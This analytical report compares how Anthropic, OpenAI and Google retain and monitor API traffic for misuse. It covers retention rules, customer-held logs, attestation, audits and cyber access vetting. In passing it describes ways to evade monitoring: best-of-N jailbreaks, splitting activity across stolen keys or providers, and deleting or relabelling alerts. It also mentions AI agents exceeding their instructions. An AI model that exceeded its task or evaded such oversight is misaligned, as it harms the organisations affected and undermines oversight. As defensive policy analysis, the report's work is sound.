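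The rule applies on every cloud platform because, in Anthropic's words, "These policies follow the model." If one cloud had been exempt, anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could have used the model there.

Most customers noticed no change, because consumer plans and ordinary API accounts already kept text. The rule affected customers with ZDR. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) points out that it overrode agreements they had already negotiated and offered no way to opt out. These customers could limit the effect by turning on retention in one workspace, a separate area within their account, and keeping ZDR in the others, or by staying with older models.

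Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June to comply with a US export control directive. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retention rule still in force.

### Who can read the stored text

The June version of the policy, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, let employees open a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer requested it in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read the conversations, using tools that stopped them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. A tamper-proof log would record each time they opened a conversation, and they could not suppress its entries.

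By October the wording was looser. In Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a flag for "potential harm" is only an example of when a person may look at the text, and the sentence about exporting and copying has been removed, though the log remains. The exceptions to deletion have also widened. In June, Anthropic would keep text beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. In October, a flag from an automated system was enough, although Anthropic's list of Covered Models still refers to an investigation. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, but most customers can judge only by the wording.

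The change matters because most flagged text is likely to be innocent. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years under its general policy. If a security firm's ordinary work sets off the classifiers, Anthropic could keep much of the firm's text for far longer than 30 days.

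The log should deter a reviewer from snooping, but only if someone reads it. Anthropic lets eligible organisations add their own encryption keys and audit logs that show them when Anthropic staff open their data, while other customers have to trust Anthropic to check the log.

Anthropic promised Bedrock customers in its June policy that their text would stay in their AWS environment, but AWS warned in its launch announcement that the text would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". AWS has since resolved this conflict by keeping the text itself. AWS staff may review flagged requests, and AWS does not share the text with Anthropic, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This is very different from how AWS treats the models it offers by default.

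| Models on Bedrock | Text that AWS keeps to detect abuse |
|---|---|
| Claude models older than Fable 5 | None |
| Most OpenAI models | Flagged requests, for up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All requests, for up to 30 days |

Keeping only flagged requests exposes far fewer innocent customers but would miss a campaign in which no single request looks bad enough to flag. Leaving the text with AWS also makes some patterns harder to see, because if a group splits its work between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, neither company holds all of it.

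### What 30 days of text can catch

A provider can sometimes spot a pattern without the text. Anthropic keeps its safety classifier scores for seven years for all products, according to its *Data input controls and audit*. Scores alone would probably expose a crude best-of-N attack, because hundreds of suspicious requests from one account stand out. They would be less useful against a campaign like the one in 2025, whose individual requests might have scored low. Investigators also can't run an improved classifier on deleted text.

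However, the rule adds less protection than its scope suggests. Anthropic was already keeping the text of any criminal who opened an ordinary API account, because those accounts don't have ZDR. The new evidence comes from customers that used to be exempt, and it could reveal a dishonest employee, an end user who abuses the customer's product, or a thief with the customer's key. The rule also covers cloud platforms, where a customer could previously use Claude without leaving any stored text for investigators.

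Anthropic's best argument for retention is that it helps detect the use of stolen keys. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described attackers who took over a customer's account or key and used it against that customer's own systems, employees or customers. Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In these cases, retention reduces the customer's privacy but also protects the customer. In a case that Anthropic published in September, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks, a period that a 30-day window would cover.

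None of the cases in that September report shows the rule's effect because, as Anthropic notes, they all involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. The cases also do not show how much misuse went undetected among customers with ZDR.

### Objections from customers

Microsoft, which offers Fable 5 on its own cloud, quickly limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relays a Reuters report of 10 June that cited The Verge. The restriction applied to the menu from which staff choose a model in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees to Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that other Claude models stayed on the menu because they ran under ZDR. These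 accounts are second-hand, but Microsoft's different treatment of the models suggests that its concern was retention rather than Anthropic as a supplier.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would then have held its private test questions. An organisation can therefore have good reason to refuse retention even if no regulator is involved.

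Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had given up its position as a neutral broker between customers and model makers. Farris also objected that security teams had no warning, because the setting that allowed data sharing went live in the same minute as the models. A German user quoted by InfoQ called the change "a deal breaker". Another user handled health data and could not legally share it without a special agreement, which their employer had with AWS but not with Anthropic.

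AWS has decided to keep the text itself, which resolves much of this. Anthropic also now lists several ways for healthcare organisations to use Covered Models under such an agreement, and the 30-day rule applies to all of them. Medical data can therefore be retained under the rule if the right contracts are in place.

Banks and law firms raised similar problems. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important, and that many in regulated industries "found it difficult to use models with data retention". Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or non-public financial information, so they wanted their own staff to do any reviewing. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate these complaints about its own policy. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing,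 2026) reports that such firms could not adopt the models because storing the data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That is too sweeping, since the GDPR allows personal data to be stored under certain conditions. A bank may still reasonably decide that using the models is not worth the paperwork and risk.

The security chiefs of two customers, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, praised the rule in statements that Anthropic published with the first version of the policy. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces these statements. Stripe later also welcomed the plan to let customers hold the logs themselves, so its support for monitoring did not mean it preferred to leave the data with Anthropic.

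### OpenAI's offer and the temporary exemption

In its August risk report, Anthropic called the retention rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and saw real risks to its commercial success, especially if competitors did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the passage.

OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. Apparently referring to Anthropic, though not by name, it said that some recent releases had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' security obligations.

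The two companies partly agreed about detection. OpenAI accepted that serious risks may appear only across several interactions and that its existing checks under ZDR covered each interaction separately. It promised a system that would find patterns across interactions without letting its staff read the text, but at the time that system was still being tested with early customers. OpenAI was therefore selling ZDR before it had shown that it could detect these risks, which Anthropic's rule was meant to address.

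News that Anthropic was changing its own policy came out the next day. The company confirmed the change around the start of September. It announced a system in which customers would store the monitoring data, and offered some of them ZDR on Fable models until that system was ready. Willing presents this as a retreat after businesses objected. Customer pressure probably mattered more than OpenAI's announcement, because Anthropic could hardly have consulted 100 companies overnight.

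Willing's headline overstates the retreat, though. The 30-day rule remains the default for every Covered Model, and the temporary exemption has several conditions:

- It covers the Fable models but not Mythos.
- The customer must be eligible. Anthropic intends the option for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it hard for them to let Anthropic hold their data.
- The customer may use it only for its own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend it to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.
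- Anthropic's usage policy and its real-time classifiers still apply, and it can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

On Bedrock the exemption runs until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will again keep all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

Limiting the exemption to internal applications is sensible because a bank knows who its employees are and can discipline them, whereas a public app may have thousands of end users whom nobody has checked. But the limit doesn't deal with stolen keys. Someone who steals an exempt bank's key can use a very capable model, and Anthropic will have no text to examine afterwards. Anthropic made this offer only a few weeks after calling retention essential. It may have judged that a few months of reduced monitoring was a small risk with customers it had vetted, or it may have wanted to stop losing sales.

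### When a court wants the logs

A court can override a provider's promise to delete text after 30 days. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over its use of the newspaper's articles, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would normally have deleted, even for chats that users had erased. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without ZDR. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu or API customers with ZDR. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said that the ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data.

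OpenAI challenged the order and lost. The two sides later agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs stopped on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. An API customer that sent a prompt in June 2025 and expected OpenAI to delete it by July could therefore find that OpenAI still had it months later, because of a dispute that didn't involve the customer.

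Anthropic's rule has the same weakness, since one of its exceptions to deletion applies when the law requires Anthropic to keep the data. A customer that gave up ZDR to use Fable 5 lost the protection that had worked for OpenAI's API customers in 2025. Anthropic's access controls restrict its own reviewers but don't limit what a judge can order.

Farris raised a related worry about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. European customers of Bedrock were already dealing with an American company, but now there would be a month of stored text for authorities to demand. Forrester noted that the 30-day period matched a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and thought this brought safety monitoring closer to "potential government visibility". The match is weak evidence of a link, because the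 order concerned access to models and 30 days was already the usual retention period for API data.

### Where dissatisfied customers can go

A customer that dislikes the rule can stay with an older Claude model under ZDR, which keeps at least some of its business with Anthropic, or move to OpenAI. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no figure, so the size of Anthropic's loss is unclear. Anthropic decided within three months to make an exception, which suggests that the loss, or the fear of it, was substantial.

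The third choice is to run a downloadable model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, large and small, were adopting downloadable Chinese models. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar such models from federal contract work. They said companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their report therefore shows that switching is a realistic option, but it does not show that retention rules drive companies to switch.

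The commercial argument against retention is strongest when only one provider requires it. If Anthropic keeps logs and OpenAI doesn't, a customer can avoid logging by switching to OpenAI, and Anthropic loses income without detecting much more misuse. A common standard would stop customers from avoiding retention by switching between the leading providers, but they could still switch to downloadable models.

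However, a provider that keeps nothing has very little evidence for investigating misuse. If a victim reports that an attack came through a particular account, the provider can't read the account's requests. It also can't check an appeal from a customer who says a flag was false unless the customer supplies the text. OpenAI plans to handle appeals under zero data retention (ZDR) this way, which works when the customer is honest and has good records, but a dishonest customer can refuse to provide the text.

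Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can still use classifiers to block requests as they arrive, and it can close the account. It can do neither when a company runs a downloadable model on its own machines. If a retention rule pushed many customers to such models, less of their use would be monitored than under ZDR.

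## Monitoring data kept by the customer: the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google designs

Someone has to keep the text of requests for a while to detect misuse spread over several of them, but it doesn't have to be the provider. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks a model about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question could come from a researcher, but together they may be preparation for a break-in. Software can connect them only if the first question is still stored when the second arrives.

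Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all designed systems that let software make this connection while keeping the text away from their own employees, usually by storing it in the customer's cloud account. IBM's customers also hold the records that could be used as evidence against them, but they measure their own usage, whereas in the AI designs the provider or a cloud company runs the software that reads the records.

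### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026. The public beta followed in late November (Pogorelec 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Suppose an employee of a bank that has turned on every part of EFS asks Houze's two questions.

1. The bank's software sends the first question to Anthropic, which runs the model and returns the answer. A classifier checks this single request and finds nothing wrong.
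2. The prompt and response go to storage in the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with a key that the bank holds. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of the bank's recent traffic. When the second question arrives, they can connect it with the first.
4. If the pattern looks like serious misuse, the system creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it from storage or through an API.
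5. The bank's own staff investigate and decide what to do.

The automated systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

Anthropic says that storage in the customer's account, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic's staff could therefore still review the data of a customer that chooses only the storage. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store, read and move the data.

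Anthropic calls this zero data retention (ZDR), but the term's meaning has changed. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. The customer now always holds a copy, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. A court order would probably go to the bank, which could contest it itself, whereas in 2025 OpenAI's API customers had to leave OpenAI to argue over their logs.

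EFS also doesn't cover every feature. Some, such as uploading files or running code on Anthropic's machines, still leave data with Anthropic, and the API doesn't necessarily block a customer from using them. An employee can therefore leave data with Anthropic without noticing. Anthropic turns off a few other features under EFS, including the one that processes large batches of requests in the background.

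The encryption key gives the customer control over the stored text. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the customer can see when the key is used, and Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data about an hour after the customer disables the key. But the customer can't detach the key later, and Anthropic can preserve some data outside the key's protection.

### What Anthropic receives and when it can act

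According to the announcement, flags go directly to the customer. It does not specify whether Anthropic gets a copy of each Safety Case, or even a count of them. Under the older ZDR arrangement, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If it does the same under EFS, it will know that a bank's requests scored badly but not what they contained.

Anthropic may learn even less about customers who come through a cloud company. According to Pogorelec, on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and keeps the data within its own environment.

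Anthropic almost certainly keeps the right to suspend an EFS customer. Its general enforcement powers do not depend on where the logs are stored, and it kept them under the temporary ZDR exemption too. But if Safety Cases go only to the customer, Anthropic will have difficulty knowing when to suspend one, because it has to rely on its checks of single requests, complaints from victims and what the customer chooses to report.

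Anthropic says in its documentation that it may keep flagged text for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. It states no exception for EFS customers, yet it also promises them that it keeps no copy after the transfer. A bank would want the contract to settle which statement applies, because flagged text is what its lawyers will worry about.

Anthropic expected retained text to help it reduce false positives, but it has given up that benefit too, because it does not use EFS data to train classifiers. If a hospital's ordinary work keeps triggering the monitoring, the hospital may have to volunteer examples before the problem improves.

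### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It keeps a ZDR customer's text on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related requests, much as they do under EFS.

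The main difference is what happens after a flag. The bank would receive the full alert. OpenAI would receive the category of activity and its severity, and could then decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff would not see the two questions unless the bank chose to share them, perhaps to appeal or to help with an investigation.

A category and a severity can be quite informative when OpenAI knows who the customer is. A severe cyber alert is more worrying from a chain of florists than from a company that tests other firms' security. But OpenAI can't tell from the signal whether the cause is a criminal employee, a stolen API key or an AI agent that went beyond its task, so it may suspend an account by mistake. Some honest customers would also find it hard to appeal. For example, a law firm that works with privileged documents may be forbidden to show OpenAI the text that would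 clear it.

Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, according to The Next Web. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The August preview contains little technical detail. The Next Web observed that until the white paper appeared, outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim that software can trace patterns across requests without anyone at the company reading them.

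### Google's rules by model and contract

Google has three monitoring regimes. Which one applies to a customer depends on the model it uses and whether it is on Google Cloud's standard online terms or has a negotiated "master agreement".

| Models | What Google logs | Longest storage | Review by Google's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Google models | Prompts, once a classifier detects suspicious activity | 90 days | Yes on standard terms; customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default |
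| "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and responses | 30 days | Flagged prompts on standard terms; none by default under a master agreement |
| The most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | 30 days | Flagged prompts |

For most Google models, then, the customers with enough bargaining power to negotiate a contract get the least monitoring. Google may have vetted them more carefully, but a large customer can do more damage than a small one.

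The second regime is the closest to EFS. By December 2026 it covered a single model, a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. If the bank had a master agreement and its employee asked this model the two questions, Google would store them in the bank's own cloud environment and analyse them automatically. Google describes these logs as consistent with ZDR because its terms give it no right to have a person read them. However, Google does not encrypt the logs with the bank's key, so the bank can't cut off Google's access by disabling the key.

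Part of the analysis uses what Google calls "anonymized shingles". A shingle is a short run of consecutive words, and programs compare sets of them to find texts that are nearly the same. For example, the prompts "scan this network for open ports tonight" and "scan this network for open ports now" each contain five runs of three words, and four of the runs appear in both. There are six different runs in all, so the similarity is 4/6, or 67%. A program could store only a hash of each run and still calculate the similarity. Google doesn't explain how it uses shingles, but the method should be good at detecting best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the requests are nearly identical. It would not connect Houze's two questions, which need not share any phrases.

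The third regime applies to Claude Fable and Mythos and to OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Under it, Google logs everything for up to 30 days by default, even if the customer chose OpenAI for its promise of zero data retention (ZDR). A customer can ask for an exemption, which the model maker must approve. An administrator has to accept these terms once for each project, so a company can keep its staff off the models by limiting who has permission to accept them.

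Google's page says customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models must share their data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's documentation says the data stays inside Google's environment. One of the two is probably out of date.

The table compares the designs at the point where they protect the customer most.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Google Frontier Models under a master agreement |
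|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a planned version | Customer's Google Cloud environment |
| Whose key encrypts it | Customer's | Customer's, in the version OpenAI hosts | Google's |
| What the customer receives | Safety Case | Full alert | Not specified |
| What the provider receives | Not specified | Category and severity | Results of automated analysis |
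| Who reviews the text | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | Nobody at Google |

### Proving which program read the text

In all three designs, software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. A key lets the bank cut off access, but while access is allowed, the bank can't easily tell whether an approved program or a curious engineer is reading its logs, so it has to trust what the provider says about its systems.

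Confidential computing would reduce the need for trust. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a computer normally decrypts data in memory to work on it. An administrator with enough control of the machine can copy the data from there. A processor built for confidential computing keeps the program's memory encrypted and blocks the administrator and everything else on the machine from reading it.

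The customer also needs to know which program is inside. Remote attestation provides that proof, and the bank could use it as follows.

1. As the monitoring program loads, the processor calculates a hash of it. Any change to the program would produce a different hash.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends the result to the bank.
3. The bank's system checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has approved.
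4. If they match, the system releases the key that decrypts the bank's logs.

An engineer who swapped in a program that copied prompts would change the hash, and the bank's system would withhold the key.

Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program is harmless. An approved program could still be written to leak a sentence of a prompt in an alert, and somebody has to read the code to rule that out. Providers have good reason not to publish their classifiers, because attackers could practise evading them. An outside laboratory could inspect the program in confidence and publish only its hash.

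Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's preview and Google's page on abuse monitoring do not mention either technology, though OpenAI is at least studying both. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, that such tools can provide stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone. The abstract describes an area still being explored and does not connect the tools to any product on sale.

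Tetali also listed unsolved problems: where to draw the boundary of trust, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because a provider may need to change its monitoring program every week as attackers change their methods, and each new version has a new hash. The bank must then approve every update, which is slow, or trust whoever signs them, which brings back much of the original problem. Incidents are also difficult, because engineers usually repair a fault by looking at the data that caused it.

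A broader survey, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen are already based on technology that a major company runs commercially. But Ansari considers them ready only for users of low or medium ability, and only if the "deployer", a category that includes businesses building on someone else's model, cooperates. A hostile deployer might subvert attestation or lie about which model it runs, and Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, though a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

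The warning about deployers is important here because the attestation described above protects the bank from the provider, but not the provider from the bank. If the monitoring program runs on the customer's machines, the provider needs its own proof that the customer hasn't altered it. The provider also needs to know that the program was given all the data. To check this, the provider could keep a hash of each prompt it processes, without the prompt itself, and have the program check that nothing is missing from the customer's store.

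### An honest firm with stolen credentials

EFS suits this case best. The firm wants the thief out as much as Anthropic does, and its staff can quickly find out whether anyone there sent the flagged requests, while Anthropic would have to guess. In the September case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. An early flag to the key's owner might have ended the attacks within a day or two.

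Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the alert queue. In the earlier example of ten million requests, two rounds of automated checks left 189 flags, which take about 16 hours to read. A large bank has enough staff for that, but a start-up with no security team may not read a Friday night alert until Monday, which gives the thief the whole weekend to use the key. In OpenAI's design, OpenAI can suspend the key itself if it receives a severe signal and the customer doesn't respond.

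A thief who had stolen administrative access to the firm's cloud account as well as an API key could perhaps delete the stored text or the Safety Cases before anybody saw them. Sending a copy of every alert to a separate system would make this harder.

When a thief uses a customer's account to attack others, fully automated review may leave the victims worse off. During the espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic's investigators traced related accounts and warned organisations that the attackers had targeted. With fully automated review, nobody at Anthropic can read the targets' names, so the customer would have to warn them. It may be reluctant to tell strangers that the attack came through its account.

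A thief could also hide the work by splitting it between several stolen keys. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether EFS compares different customers' accounts. If EFS doesn't, a thief with keys from ten firms could keep the activity at each one too low to attract attention.

### A firm with one rogue employee

If the bank's employee really was planning a break-in, the bank can match the account to a person, check whether the questions relate to that person's job, and take away access the same day. Large companies already watch for this kind of threat, and those that Anthropic consulted wanted help extending their monitoring to AI agents. Flagging the activity to the customer is useful in such cases, provided that the flag reaches someone other than the employee responsible.

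That condition could fail fairly easily, because the people most likely to review alerts are security specialists, who have the skills to misuse a model for hacking. A sensible firm would also send serious alerts to its compliance department.

The bank's interests also differ somewhat from the provider's. It may dismiss the employee quietly and tell neither the provider nor the people the employee attacked. OpenAI would still have the category and severity, so it could ask what happened. But it can't see that one person out of 5,000 was responsible, and its main threat is to suspend the whole bank's access.

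Anthropic addressed a version of this problem for platforms and resellers in October 2026, when it introduced "user profiles", which let a platform identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that end customer and leave the rest of the platform running, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The platform can check whether a restriction is in force and ask to be notified when one starts or ends.

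Like end-user identifiers, user profiles depend on the platform's honesty, because Anthropic does not verify the details. Profiles also fall outside EFS, and Anthropic keeps them until the platform deletes them, so a platform that moves its prompts out of Anthropic's reach may still be giving Anthropic information about its customers. Employers could identify their staff in a similar way, and a bank might well prefer sending a code for each employee to risking the loss of its whole account.

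### A firm whose management is the violator

Now suppose the directors of a security company are using the model to break into a competitor's network. If the flag goes only to the company, the directors learn that their activity was detected. They can mark the Safety Case as authorised testing and change their methods before the next attempt. An honest review then depends on an employee being willing to report the directors.

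OpenAI's design does better because OpenAI receives the category and severity whatever the directors want. OpenAI can suspend the account after repeated severe signals, or ask for an explanation. But it can't make the directors share the relevant text, and a company whose real business is security testing has a plausible excuse. OpenAI would have to choose between accepting the excuse and suspending a customer that might be innocent.

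Under Google's second regime, automated analysis could reveal the pattern to Google, but if the customer had a master agreement, nobody at Google could read the prompts to confirm it. For its other two regimes, Google describes contacting the customer about flagged prompts and suspending access if the behaviour continues. It doesn't list these steps for its Frontier Models, although its general terms presumably allow them.

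Clauses that forbid a purpose are even harder to check. Anthropic's list of what EFS looks for may be incomplete, but it does not include surveillance. A company whose managers used Claude to track people without their consent might never receive a Safety Case, because each translated transcript would look like office work. In that case, moving the logs to the customer would have removed a chance of human review without adding useful detection.

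Screening customers first helps a little. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, makes access depend on confirmed eligibility. A regulated bank with a reputation to protect has more to lose than a company registered last month. But the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to apply, and a check at sign-up can't show what managers will do a year later.

A customer that disables its key or empties its storage also stops the monitoring from working, perhaps within an hour. The provider could treat this as IBM treats missing reports, and stop serving its most capable models to that customer until the monitoring works again.

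### Whether an outside auditor could attest to flag handling

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's preview describes an outside check on what customers do with their flags. KPMG, which has counted software for TIBCO and IBM, is among the companies Anthropic consulted about EFS, but the announcement mentions no auditing role for KPMG.

Such a check seems feasible. The auditor would need a complete list of flags from someone other than the customer. Because Safety Cases contain no prompts, whoever runs the detection software could supply the list without exposing the customer's text. If sharing the list were unacceptable, the software could number the cases consecutively, so that a deleted case would leave a gap.

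The auditor would then visit the customer, confirm that someone had dealt with every case in time, and reread the text behind some of them. A random sample is good at revealing carelessness. If a customer has had 189 flags and mishandled ten, an auditor who rereads 60 has about a 98% chance of finding at least one mishandled case. But if managers are hiding a project that raised only one flag, the chance of finding it falls to 60/189, or about 32%. The auditor should therefore read all the severe cases and sample only the rest.

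An audit months later would come too late to stop the thief who stole the honest firm's key, though it would show whether the firm normally answers its alerts quickly. It would help more against the rogue employee, because the auditor does not rely on the employee's account and might notice that one person kept closing cases about their own work.

Dishonest managers are a harder problem, because they could show the auditor a forged letter in which a client authorises the break-in. In cyber security cases, the auditor can ask the owner of the target network whether they authorised it, which is much more reliable than checking the customer's files. This works less well for surveillance, where the auditor would have to ask the people listed in a spreadsheet whether they had agreed to be included, and could alarm them or reveal a lawful investigation.

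The auditor can attest only to what the software flagged, so they would miss any other misuse unless they also read a sample of unflagged text. Even then, if one request in every 100,000 is a violation, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of containing a violation. When the auditor finds a breach, the case number, category and finding would be enough for the provider to suspend the customer.

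## Checking customers before granting access: the cyber security access programmes

Audits and alerts come after a customer has started using a model. Providers also check some customers beforehand, and OpenAI and Anthropic now do this in detail for cyber security work. OpenAI once checked every product built on its models in advance, but it has stopped doing so.

### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

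When OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, developers could experiment with it but needed approval before releasing a product. They filled in a form, and OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. Some rules were very specific. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

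OpenAI dropped the review in stages. In November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were using the platform, OpenAI (2021) abolished the waiting list but still reviewed each application before it went live. From October 2022 developers could launch once they had submitted a form, as long as they followed the rules and sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user. The form asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. Two weeks later OpenAI stopped requiring registration and relied on monitoring.

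OpenAI expected monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to its explanation, which a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. That is plausible, because a reviewer sees only what the developer chooses to show, while monitoring covers what the product does, including after the developer changes it. Reviewing so many products by hand must also have been expensive. But the explanation included no figures, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to make signing up easier.

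Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's policy has again required advance approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for businesses that let other people use its models directly. A company that just builds a model into its own product doesn't need approval.

### Daybreak, OpenAI's programme

Cyber security is a good candidate for advance checks because knowing who the customer is can help a provider tell a security tester's request for an exploit from a criminal's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) proposes restricting dangerous capabilities in general to vetted users and purposes, as one of several defences that also include monitoring and training the model to refuse.

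OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue makes several general-purpose models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Red also covers exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Red customers get a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals from OpenAI's flagship Astra models. A newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

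Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in. They also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations first complete a business check run by Persona, an identity verification company. OpenAI then checks whether the customer is suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

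Under the programme's terms as of August 2026, the customer warrants that its application is true and promises to report any material change. It may use the access only for authorised, defensive security work by its own staff. If its account is used in breach of these terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. A dishonest applicant therefore risks having to pay for such claims as well as losing its account, provided OpenAI can find it and it has the money to pay.

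Members also accept some monitoring. Approval doesn't include zero data retention (ZDR), and a customer that has ZDR generally needs Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API. OpenAI can also demand further documents as a condition of continued access. This is weaker than an audit clause because it gives OpenAI no right to inspect the customer's systems.

### Anthropic's three tiers

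Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with one level of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the program has had three levels since October.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
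| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include the newer Mythos models. In June, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to approved partners, but an independent researcher with a passport can now apply to use this kind of model. The tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards, but Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

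For Defense Access, individuals show photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants describe their security work. Red Team Access requires evidence of a track record. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A company's in-house team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

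Applicants also attest to their own security, which for the two higher tiers includes background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These statements are self-certification, much like an IBM customer's reports. Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules, for example by withholding special access from a workspace until its API key settings comply, but it can't confirm that an employer ran a background check.

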